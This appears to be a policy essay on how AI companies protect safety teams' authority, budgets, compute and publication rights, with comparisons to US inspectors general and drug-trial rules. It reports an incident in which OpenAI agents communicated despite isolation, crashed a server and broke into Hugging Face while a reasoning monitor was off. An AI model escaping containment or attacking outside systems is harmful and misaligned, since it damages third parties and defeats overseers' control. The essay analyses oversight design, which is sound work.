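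OpenAI then made commitments about the committee to two attorneys general in return for their consent to its restructuring in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

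The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had also held up a release on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. The public does not know which models these were, or whether management would have delayed them anyway.

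Apart from Kolter, most of the nonprofit's directors have also sat on the board of the company they oversee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named a second such director, although it had added two new directors to both boards. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He would satisfy Delaware's condition if he stays off the company's board. California's version calls for a "current" director, which, read strictly, means someone already serving in October 2025.

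The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The committee also depends on management for information. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings and receives the papers its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety and security, but he does not see what management leaves out of those papers.

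The committee could get around this by using another paragraph of the memorandum, which lets the nonprofit ask for the company's employees, research and models when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this right to obtain its own analysts and question researchers directly, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

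### Anthropic's officer and trust, and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. In the May 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the underlying report and staff feedback. The officer also had to tell the board promptly about breaches of the policy that posed a material risk. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but kept the post.

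On paper, this gave Anthropic's directors more of the original evidence than OpenAI has promised its committee chair. The weak point is that in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He knows the models well and has the authority to be heard, but he helps build what he is judging and owns a large stake in the company's success. An internal auditor with the same conflicts of interest would have to hand the review to someone else.

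The trust has a less direct role. It does not supervise safety staff or approve releases, but it can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic designed it so that its appointees would eventually form a majority of the board. By 2025 it had chosen Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, as Caputo notes, and they choose their own successors. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic disclosed when it announced the trust in 2023.

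Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Two executives chair its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles. A second council, under co-founder Shane Legg, deals with the risks of more general AI. Under the 2025 versions of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, councils like these review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous capability. The framework does not give the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, a role in that review. They may well hear about serious problems, but no published rule guarantees it.

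| Body | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it | What directors see without a management filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Management | The chief executive | No guaranteed access |
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, after warning California of any change in powers | Only what the company's board also receives, unless the nonprofit asks for more |
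| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | The company; no published procedure | Decides jointly with the chief executive | The full report and staff feedback, under the 2025 policy |
| Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | A large majority of shareholders | The same report and feedback, under the 2025 policy |
| Google DeepMind, review councils | Management | No published rule | No guaranteed access for Alphabet's board |

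### Schuett's case for internal audit

None of these bodies has the job of checking whether the company's safety procedures work and telling the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies should create a team to do this. He starts from a model that most listed companies use. The people who build and sell a product are the first line of defence against its risks, specialists who advise and challenge them are the second, and internal audit is the third. An AI company's safety assessors mostly belong to the second line. They would tell the board how dangerous a model is, and the internal auditor would advise it on how far to trust their findings.

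An auditor could ask why the company tests for some capabilities and not others, and whether laboratory results predict what happens in use. The auditor could also sit in when staff discuss a worrying result, since people who have spent months on a model may talk themselves into a reassuring interpretation. Schuett is especially worried about promises to pause development. A pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and they may follow the letter of the policy without much thought. An auditor would check for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading the files.

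Schuett acknowledges that audits would annoy people and could delay a release by weeks or months, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, which is a serious obstacle if independence without competence achieves as little as Abbott and colleagues found.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that a company could deal with the shortage of people by employing a chief auditor and bringing in outside specialists for particular jobs. They also distinguish between auditing a model, the systems around it, and the company's decision-making. Model audits give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly. An audit of who can override a safety decision is cheaper, stays useful for longer,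 and needs fewer AI specialists, so a company could begin there.

The law gives companies some reason to do this. Many AI developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to assign someone to check their management of the most serious risks and report to the board, but lets them choose the form this takes. A company that lists on the New York Stock Exchange must also have an internal audit function within a year of listing, though auditors hired for this will mainly know about accounts.

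### What an auditor could have told OpenAI's board

The main objection to any reporting line that ends at the board is that directors see only what reaches them. Schuett agrees, and treats this as the reason for having an auditor. Part-time directors rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. An auditor also chooses what to report, but has less to lose from bad news than executives do.

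The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test case because much of the timeline is public. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Nobody outside the company knows whether the board's committee had heard about the earlier signs.

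The news seems to have stopped with engineers who thought the problem was manageable. Nothing in this account suggests that an executive hid it from the board. A direct line from the head of safety to the directors would not have helped if the head of safety had not heard either. An annual audit would probably have missed the problem too, since the whole sequence took about two months. Gomez and colleagues note that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three past releases at once.

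An earlier audit might still have found the underlying weakness. OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. Auditors routinely check things like whether a monitor is switched on, and doing so does not require deep knowledge of AI. But they would have needed access to technical records. Gomez and colleagues warn that such access makes leaks and theft more likely, and suggest giving auditors different levels of access or having them work in a sealed environment.

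The objection therefore counts against relying on anyone's judgement, including an auditor's, about what the board needs to know. A company can reduce that reliance by listing events that must be reported automatically to the board's safety committee: a model escaping its test environment, a monitor failing to run, a test being waived, or an executive overriding an assessor. The committee should also receive each full assessment when the chief executive does, and meet its author in private. The auditor can then check samples of the company's records for events that should have been reported to the committee but were not.

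Such a list would produce false alarms, and part-time directors could not sort through them alone. They would need at least a few technically trained staff whom the committee itself hires and pays.

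## Protecting the budget and the computing power

A safety team with a protected head and a direct line to the board can still have nothing to report if it cannot run its experiments. Testing a large model takes graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. The team also needs access to the model, often to unfinished versions not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests, and engineers who can adapt the company's software to experiments it was not designed for. Product teams want the same chips and engineers, so an executive can weaken the safety team by giving them to product teams, without dismissing or overruling anyone.

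### Ways to protect a budget

With a separate budget line, management can still cut the team's funding, but the board can see the cut because the money isn't part of a larger research budget. A multi-year grant gives more protection by fixing the amount for several years, so that one bad quarter or unwelcome paper does not change it. With a fixed share, the team receives a set percentage of the company's spending or computing capacity, so its resources grow as the company does.

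An endowment is a sum that the company hands over once, for example to trustees, who invest it and fund the team from the returns. It is the hardest of these to take back and by far the most expensive. If the trustees pay out 4% a year, a team that spends $100 million a year needs an endowment of $2.5 billion.

Giving a safety team the right to tell the board that its funds are inadequate costs a company almost nothing. Professional standards for internal auditors similarly require the head of audit to inform the board of the effects of a shortage. The board does not have to provide the money, but directors who refuse cannot later claim they were unaware of the shortage.

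### Inspectors general's budget lines

US inspectors general have a separate line in the federal budget and a right to comment on the proposed amount. Under a 2008 law, the president's budget must show each inspector general's request beside the amount the president proposes. An inspector general who thinks the president's figure would substantially inhibit the office's work can say so, and the president must pass the comment on to Congress. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the office's fiscal 2027 budget request is $107.5 million and covers 403 directly funded posts, including 105 agents and 35 lawyers.

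This protection depends on Congress, which sets the final amount. In January 2026, a spending bill spared the inspectors general at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Departments of Energy and the Interior from severe cuts and kept their funding roughly level (Bogardus, 2026, *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver*). The president's next budget again sought cuts for inspectors general.

In a May 2026 report, the GAO's own inspector general also hoped for "increased budget independence". That autumn, the inspector general's office renewed its request for a budget floor, a minimum below which its funding could not fall, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Who Watches the Watchdog?* (2026).

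### The hold on the inspectors general's council

Besides handling complaints against inspectors general, their council (CIGIE) trains their staff and hosts many of their websites. Its funding looked safe on paper. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* sets out a budget of $22.5 million, of which the council asked Congress for only $1.85 million directly. The rest was to come from the 72 member offices and from training fees. The council kept its money in an account with no expiry date, so it could have kept working through a government shutdown.

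But a federal agency may spend its money only as the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, releases it in instalments. On 26 September 2025, days before the new fiscal year, OMB told the council that it would release nothing. The council's acting chair, Tammy Hull, wrote to lawmakers that OMB had decided this "despite funds currently being available", according to Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*. In MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*, an OMB spokesperson explained the decision by saying that inspectors general had "become corrupt, partisan" and that the public would no longer pay for it.

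When OMB withheld money from a small body shared by inspectors general across the government, at least 15 of their websites went offline, along with their whistleblower hotlines, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Many offices put up temporary sites.

Within three days, two Republican committee chairs objected in a letter to OMB's director, Russell Vought, that Congress had already provided the money (Collins and Grassley, 2025). They asked what legal authority he had to withhold it, and why the council could not keep working while OMB reviewed it. OMB soon released $5 million for the council's committee on pandemic fraud. On 18 November it released $4.3 million to fund the council itself through January.

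That was a small part of what the council had. OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*, an online record of OMB's releases, shows $27.6 million in the account, of which OMB assigned $23.3 million to the following fiscal year. It also shows a second release of $3.1 million. The two releases for the first half of the year came to about a third of the council's planned budget for the whole year, not counting appropriations that became available automatically. The record later showed an appropriation of $5.45 million, nearly three times what the council had requested from Congress.

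The law limits this sort of delay. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, a president who proposes to cancel funding may withhold it for 45 days of continuous congressional session, and must then release it unless Congress agrees to the cancellation. A president may also propose to defer spending, but not beyond the end of the fiscal year. In December, three groups that rely on the work of inspectors general sued OMB, accusing it of trying to shut the council down (CREW, 2025). The case was still open according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget*, but no ruling can restore the seven weeks the council lost that autumn.

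The bill to abolish the council would transfer its work to OMB, the office that withheld the council's money. By late September 2026 the full House had not scheduled a vote, according to American Oversight.

The council did not control the release of its own money. Safety teams can face the same problem with computing power when one executive grants a quota but another approves each request to use it.

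### The Federal Reserve's own income

The Federal Reserve funds itself from interest on its securities and fees from banks, so it doesn't need anyone to release its money. It passes whatever it does not spend to the Treasury. In 2023 and 2024 it lost about $192 billion, mainly because it paid banks more interest than it earned. It did not have to ask Congress for help, and recorded the losses to deduct from future payments to the Treasury.

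A safety team has no income of its own. An endowment is the nearest equivalent, but it would still matter who could draw on it. The Federal Reserve funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, at the request of the bureau's director, so the bureau does not depend on an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 Vought, who was temporarily running the bureau as well as OMB, requested nothing for the next quarter even though the money was available, saying the bureau had ample reserves. In an AI company, the head of safety should be the one who draws on the team's funds.

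### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power, or "compute", to a safety effort in July 2023, when it founded the Superalignment team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. It did not state how much compute it had secured, or whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

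Even the team did not know how OpenAI would calculate the 20% of computing power it had promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never defined this. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Kahn published his article in May 2024, just after OpenAI closed the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its chips through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but the company's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part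 in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered Kahn's questions.

The team produced research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. According to one source, the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted as a director to dismiss Sam Altman. Another said that the team had been short from the start. If the five are right, the team may have suffered because of a boardroom dispute. If the other source is right, OpenAI may never have set up a way to deliver the computing power it had promised. Kahn's sources also said that only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. All of them were anonymous, and some may have been loyal to the team, but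 they agreed that it did not get the computing power it was promised, which also fits Jan Leike's public complaint.

That summer, members of the U.S. Senate asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the pledge and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not a single team. Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV reproduced, giving the figure as "at least 20% of the computing resources".

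OpenAI's reply is partly right. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, it described the new effort as an addition to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If the 20% covers all safety work, OpenAI can count tests that it would have run anyway. Altman also left the words "secured to date" out of his post, so a reader could easily take it as a promise of a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would ever have. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI may yet keep the promise as it now interprets it, but outsiders cannot check this without a published starting figure.

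### How quickly a fixed grant shrinks

The words "secured to date" matter because AI companies add computing power quickly. Suppose a company promises a team 20% of the computing capacity it has that day, and its capacity then grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. After *t* years, the grant equals 20% ÷ 2.5^*t* of the total. The table sets the company's initial capacity at 100 units and compares this grant with two alternatives.

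| Years since the promise | Company's capacity | Fixed grant of 20 units | Fixed grant of 5 units | Units if the team gets 20% of current capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 20 |
| 1 | 250 | 8% | 2% | 50 |
| 2 | 625 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 313 |

The grant of 5 units matches the reading of OpenAI's pledge as 5% a year. The pledge takes an even smaller share of the company's capacity if the company delivers late. If it hands over 1 unit in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 in the fourth, those 17 units are only about 1.1% of its capacity at the start of the fourth year.

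A shrinking share of the computing power does not always limit the team's research. Twenty units can run the same experiments in the third year as on the first day, and plenty of useful research needs only small models. But tests of the newest model tend to need more computing power as models grow. The team also falls behind the people whose work it is supposed to check. The rest of the company has four times as much computing power as the team on the first day and 77 times as much three years later.

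A share of current capacity solves this but is hard to defend. By the third year the team would have more than three times the computing power that the whole company started with, and an executive could fairly ask whether it had enough good experiments to use it. Much of a company's capacity also goes to serving customers, who would notice the loss of a fifth of it. A smaller share of the computing power used for research, perhaps 5% or 10%, would be easier to defend. The contract would have to define "research", or management could shrink the team's share by relabelling a training run as product work. It should also include a floor in fixed units, because a percentage gives the team little protection when the company is cutting back.

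### Priority in the queue

A large computing quota can still be useless if a safety team gets access to the chips too late. Researchers usually share a cluster of GPUs, and scheduling software decides which job runs next and whether an urgent job may interrupt another.

A safety team might have a quota of 10% of a 10,000-GPU cluster, measured over a 13-week quarter. That entitles it to 13,000 GPU-weeks (a GPU-week is one chip for one week). If work on a new model has priority and fills the cluster for the first ten weeks, the safety team's tests have to wait, and then run on about 4,300 GPUs for the last three weeks. The team still receives its full 10% for the quarter, but if the company launches the model at the end of week ten, it does so before the tests have started.

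If the team instead had only 2% but could interrupt other jobs, its 2,600 GPU-weeks would let it use 1,000 GPUs for two and a half weeks before the launch. An assessor with a deadline would choose the smaller quota, while a researcher working on a two-year question would probably choose the larger one and wait.

Interrupting a big training run is expensive, so a company would be right to reserve this priority for tests that it must finish before a release. It also needs a rule for requests that nobody foresaw at the last quarterly review, like the flex requests at OpenAI. The rule could require an executive who refuses one to give written reasons and send a copy to the board's safety committee. Most refusals would be sensible and the directors would ignore them, but they would easily notice repeated refusals to the same team.

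### What companies disclose

OpenAI's reply to the senators did not include the percentage they had asked about. It is unclear whether any large AI company has published such a figure for 2025 or 2026. Readers would learn little from a total for "safety spending" without a breakdown, because a company could include its spam filters, its defences against hackers, or training that makes a model both safer and more pleasant to use.

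The public knows far more about the inspectors general's council, which has a tiny fraction of the money. Anyone can see on OpenOMB that OMB released the council's first money for the year in September every year from 2021 to 2024, and in mid-November in 2025.

An AI company could publish something similar without revealing to competitors how many chips it owns. It could report the percentage of research computing power that its safety teams were promised, the percentage they used, how many of their requests management refused, and how long their jobs waited compared with everyone else's. Scheduling software normally records most of this, so an internal auditor could check the figures against the logs.

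## Securing the right to publish

A safety team with the chips to run its experiments still does not own the results. AI companies' employment contracts normally give the employer the rights to staff members' work and bind them to confidentiality, so a researcher who publishes without permission breaks the contract. A professor with the same finding could submit it to a journal immediately. A publication right gives company researchers some of this freedom by limiting who in the company can hold a paper back, for what reasons and for how long.

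### The route from finding to paper

Suppose two researchers want to know whether teenagers who talk to a chatbot every night become lonelier. Their manager has to approve the topic, and can refuse by saying they are needed more on the next model. The privacy team controls the conversation logs and may have good reason not to link them to users' ages, but refusing would end the study. If the researchers get the data and find harm, the company's lawyers read the draft with future lawsuits in mind and may ask them to drop a comparison between two versions of the product. Communications staff read it next, and may want a paragraph on the benefits of chatbots or a publication date well away from a launch.

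Review can delay a paper until it loses its influence, even if no reviewer refuses it. If five reviewers take three weeks each, one after another, the paper comes out 15 weeks late. By then the company may be selling a newer model and can say the results no longer apply. Small chances of refusal also add up. If each of the five reviewers independently approves 90% of drafts, only 59% get through all five (0.9⁵). Real reviewers tend to object to the same drafts, so the true share is probably higher, but the drafts they block are likely to be the ones with unwelcome findings.

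Companies sometimes delay disclosing accidents as well as publishing research. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it. The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

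Companies leave the least evidence when they block research early. When a manager turns down a topic in conversation, there is no record of it, whereas somebody can leak a draft of a finished paper that lawyers block. Most public disputes concern drafts or completed studies, so they probably understate how much research companies prevent.

### Good reasons to hold something back

Some secrecy is justified. A paper that explains how to get a model's help with a biological weapon could do more harm than the risk it describes. The table lists four grounds for secrecy that most safety researchers would accept, with examples.

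| Ground | What a company can fairly withhold | What it can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | The prompts that got a model to help with a weapon | That the model helped, and how much |
| Security | A hole in a monitoring system that engineers haven't fixed | The same hole, once they have fixed it or a deadline has passed |
| Privacy | Conversations that could identify a user | Totals, and examples the researchers made up |
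| Trade secrets | Training methods, numbers of chips | Test results and the reasoning behind a judgement of risk |

A rule can limit reviewers to a list of grounds for removing material. Embarrassment, bad timing and lost sales would not be grounds. A reviewer would have to mark the passage and name the ground, and could remove that passage but not the whole paper. Reviewers would have a fixed time, say 30 days, after which the authors could publish. The paper would include a note that the company had removed something and on which ground. Authors who thought a reviewer was misusing a ground could appeal to someone outside management whom both sides had accepted in advance. Communications staff could write the company's reply to the paper but not edit the paper.

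A company can stretch the trade-secret exception more easily than any other, because almost any fact about a model is of some use to a competitor. The exception should therefore cover information that would help a competitor build a product, such as a training recipe, and exclude information about how the product treats its users.

Quality is harder to deal with. A company has a fair interest in not putting its name to bad work, but every paper has faults, so an executive who wants to block a paper can always find a reason. It would be safer to let journal or conference referees judge quality and let the company add a disclaimer.

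### Google and Google DeepMind

In Google's best-known publication dispute, the company's official objection was to a paper's quality. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to an academic conference in autumn 2020 with several co-authors, some of them also at Google. The paper surveyed the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from web pages, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google already used such models in its search engine. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

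Gebru said nobody would tell her at first who had objected or why. She offered to remove her name if Google explained how it had reviewed the paper and agreed to a more open process. Otherwise, she said, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she says it dismissed her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had been sent for review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered with internal figures suggesting that reviewers got about half of all papers with a day's notice or less.

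Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant research, but the authors could have added the missing citations. Removing the Google employees' names would not have corrected anything in the paper. The conference's referees accepted it, and it came out in March 2021.

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review earlier that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. A longer list of sensitive topics included China, location data, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light, and a senior manager told one group to "take great care to strike a positive tone".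 That group had warned in a draft that recommendation systems like YouTube's could spread disinformation and increase political polarisation, but wrote in the published paper that such systems could promote accurate information and diversity of content. Google declined to comment to Reuters, but had explained internally that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal problems.

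That explanation is plausible, and lawyers had reason to look at face analysis. But it groups harm to the company's reputation with breaches of the law, and a reviewer who is allowed to consider reputation can object to any important finding.

Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and that authors often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher doubted that the company would let anyone publish results showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than a competitor's. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said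 it gave other companies time to fix them first. DeepMind said its changes preserved researchers' ability to publish.

A six-month wait before publishing makes sense for a new training method, because it gives the company a head start. It makes much less sense for a safety finding, because people are using the flawed model in the meantime. DeepMind could keep the wait for methods and exempt findings about harm.

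### Economists at OpenAI, lawyers at Meta

Complaints about OpenAI's publication rules go back at least to 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left the company, told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what the company considered fit to publish. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI considered rigorous debate about AI's risks crucial.

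In December 2025 Wired reported a similar dispute over research on AI's effects on jobs. Four people told the magazine that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on economic harm, and that at least two members of its economics team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then told staff that the company should "build solutions" to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it had put the technology into the world. OpenAI said it had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of its research, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

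Kwon's position is reasonable for a company as a whole, but it is a bad test for whether to publish a paper. An economist who measures job losses among translators usually can't offer them a solution. Requiring a solution before publication would delay the most serious findings the longest.

Meta's record is longer and includes an early leak. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave the company's internal research to the Wall Street Journal. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the newspaper had picked the worst result, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. That was a fair point, and Facebook could have made it in 2019 by publishing the full survey.

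According to documents that current and former employees gave to Congress in 2025, Meta responded to the leak by tightening its rules on research into sensitive subjects, including children. The Washington Post reported that company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies of young people's safety in virtual reality. The lawyers suggested that researchers avoid words such as "illegal" and work through lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would keep the results out of court. Meta called this a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its headset division since the start of 2022. That figure does not show what happened to the studies that found harm, which was the subject of the accusation.

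Haugen's leak also illustrates the best argument against a publication right. Facebook got terrible headlines because it had studied teenage girls, while a competitor that had never done such research had nothing to leak. If researchers may publish whatever they find, a cautious general counsel may decide that the company should stop the research, and the public would then know less than before. Researchers therefore need a protected budget and some control over their topics as well as a right to publish. Even then, the right works best if competitors must also let their researchers publish, which no single company can arrange.

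Anthropic has the best public record so far on the right to publish, having let its societal impacts team publish a study of disempowering conversations. But the company still has to approve the team's work, and it has not published the grounds on which it could refuse.

### Inspectors general's duty to report

The Inspector General Act requires US inspectors general to report to Congress twice a year, so they do not need their agency's permission. The head of the agency must pass each report on, unaltered, within 30 days. An inspector general who finds a particularly serious problem can write to the agency's head at any time, and the head must send the letter to Congress within seven days. The twice-yearly reports must also describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office's independence, including by withholding information.

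The law allows some secrecy. Inspectors general leave classified material out of the public versions of their reports. At the Defense Department, the secretary may stop an audit to protect national security, but the inspector general must then notify congressional committees, and the secretary must explain why. A company could copy this rule by letting its chief executive veto publication, but requiring that the paper and the reasons for each veto go to the board's safety committee.

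Inspectors general have a legal duty to publish, so one who sends Congress an embarrassing report is obeying the law and doesn't have to choose between candour and loyalty to colleagues. An AI researcher who has only a right to publish must decide whether to use it, and colleagues whose shares may lose value will see that decision. A company can spare its researchers this choice by promising to publish certain studies, such as an annual survey of harm to users, whatever the results.

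### Publication clauses in drug trials

Drug companies pay university doctors to test their products, and their contracts used to control who could publish the results. In the 1980s, the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, signed such a contract with Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, and paid her to compare the drug with cheaper versions. She found that they worked equally well. A leading medical journal accepted her paper, but she withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before publication, because the contract required the company's written consent. The paper appeared in 1997, about seven years after she had finished the study.

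In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues measured how often companies restricted investigators' right to publish. Published papers rarely mention contract terms, so the researchers read the confidential protocols, or trial plans, that companies had filed with ethics committees in Copenhagen. Of 44 protocols from 1994 and 1995, 40 restricted publication. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, required its approval of the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting papers disclosed these restrictions.

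In 2001 the editors of a dozen leading medical journals announced that they would reject any study whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 44 protocols from 2004 and found similar restrictions. Their samples came from a single city, but a larger study by Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues (2016) found much the same in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of 647 industry-sponsored protocols approved there between 2000 and 2003, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 of those the company could reject the manuscript or at least review it first.

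The editors' threat probably achieved little because a sponsor seldom has to use its veto. An investigator who knows about the clause may never write the paper, which leaves editors with nothing to reject. Later reforms addressed this by making missing results visible. From 2005 the same journals accepted a trial only if its sponsor had entered it in a public register before the first patient joined. A US law of 2007 then required the results of most drug trials to be posted on a government website, generally within a year of the trial finishing, whether or not anyone published a paper.

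The reforms only partly worked. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were required to report results under the American law. About 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could have fined sponsors who missed the deadline more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities, perhaps because they had staff whose job was to report results.

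An AI company could register each study in the same way when a manager approves its topic. Competitors might learn too much from a public list, so the company could give it to the board's safety committee or an outside assessor, who would ask each year what had happened to any studies that had not led to a paper. The register would reveal blocked and abandoned papers, but not topics that managers never approved.

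The American law also requires sponsors to disclose any agreement that limits an investigator's freedom to discuss or publish the results, unless the sponsor employs the investigator. Congress apparently assumed that employees cannot publish freely. The reforms in medicine mostly helped outsiders, and recent changes at AI companies have done the same.

### What embedded assessors may publish

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access inside an AI company. Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly published on the companies' terms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reported outsiders' findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant". When METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's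 report. Lucas Sato of METR said the cuts were details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not intended as formal oversight.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced better terms, under which a team from METR would have employee-like access and publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety information, because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to read the information and share their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto findings and can require redactions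 only within categories set in advance. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories.

OpenAI followed in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models, as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Assessors can presumably refuse a delay, but those who hope to be invited back have a reason to agree. Delay matters more here than a few redacted paragraphs because a warning about a model is most useful before its launch.

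SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. Gyges also argues that METR is not properly independent, since by its own account some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant in that position might have to give up the audit.

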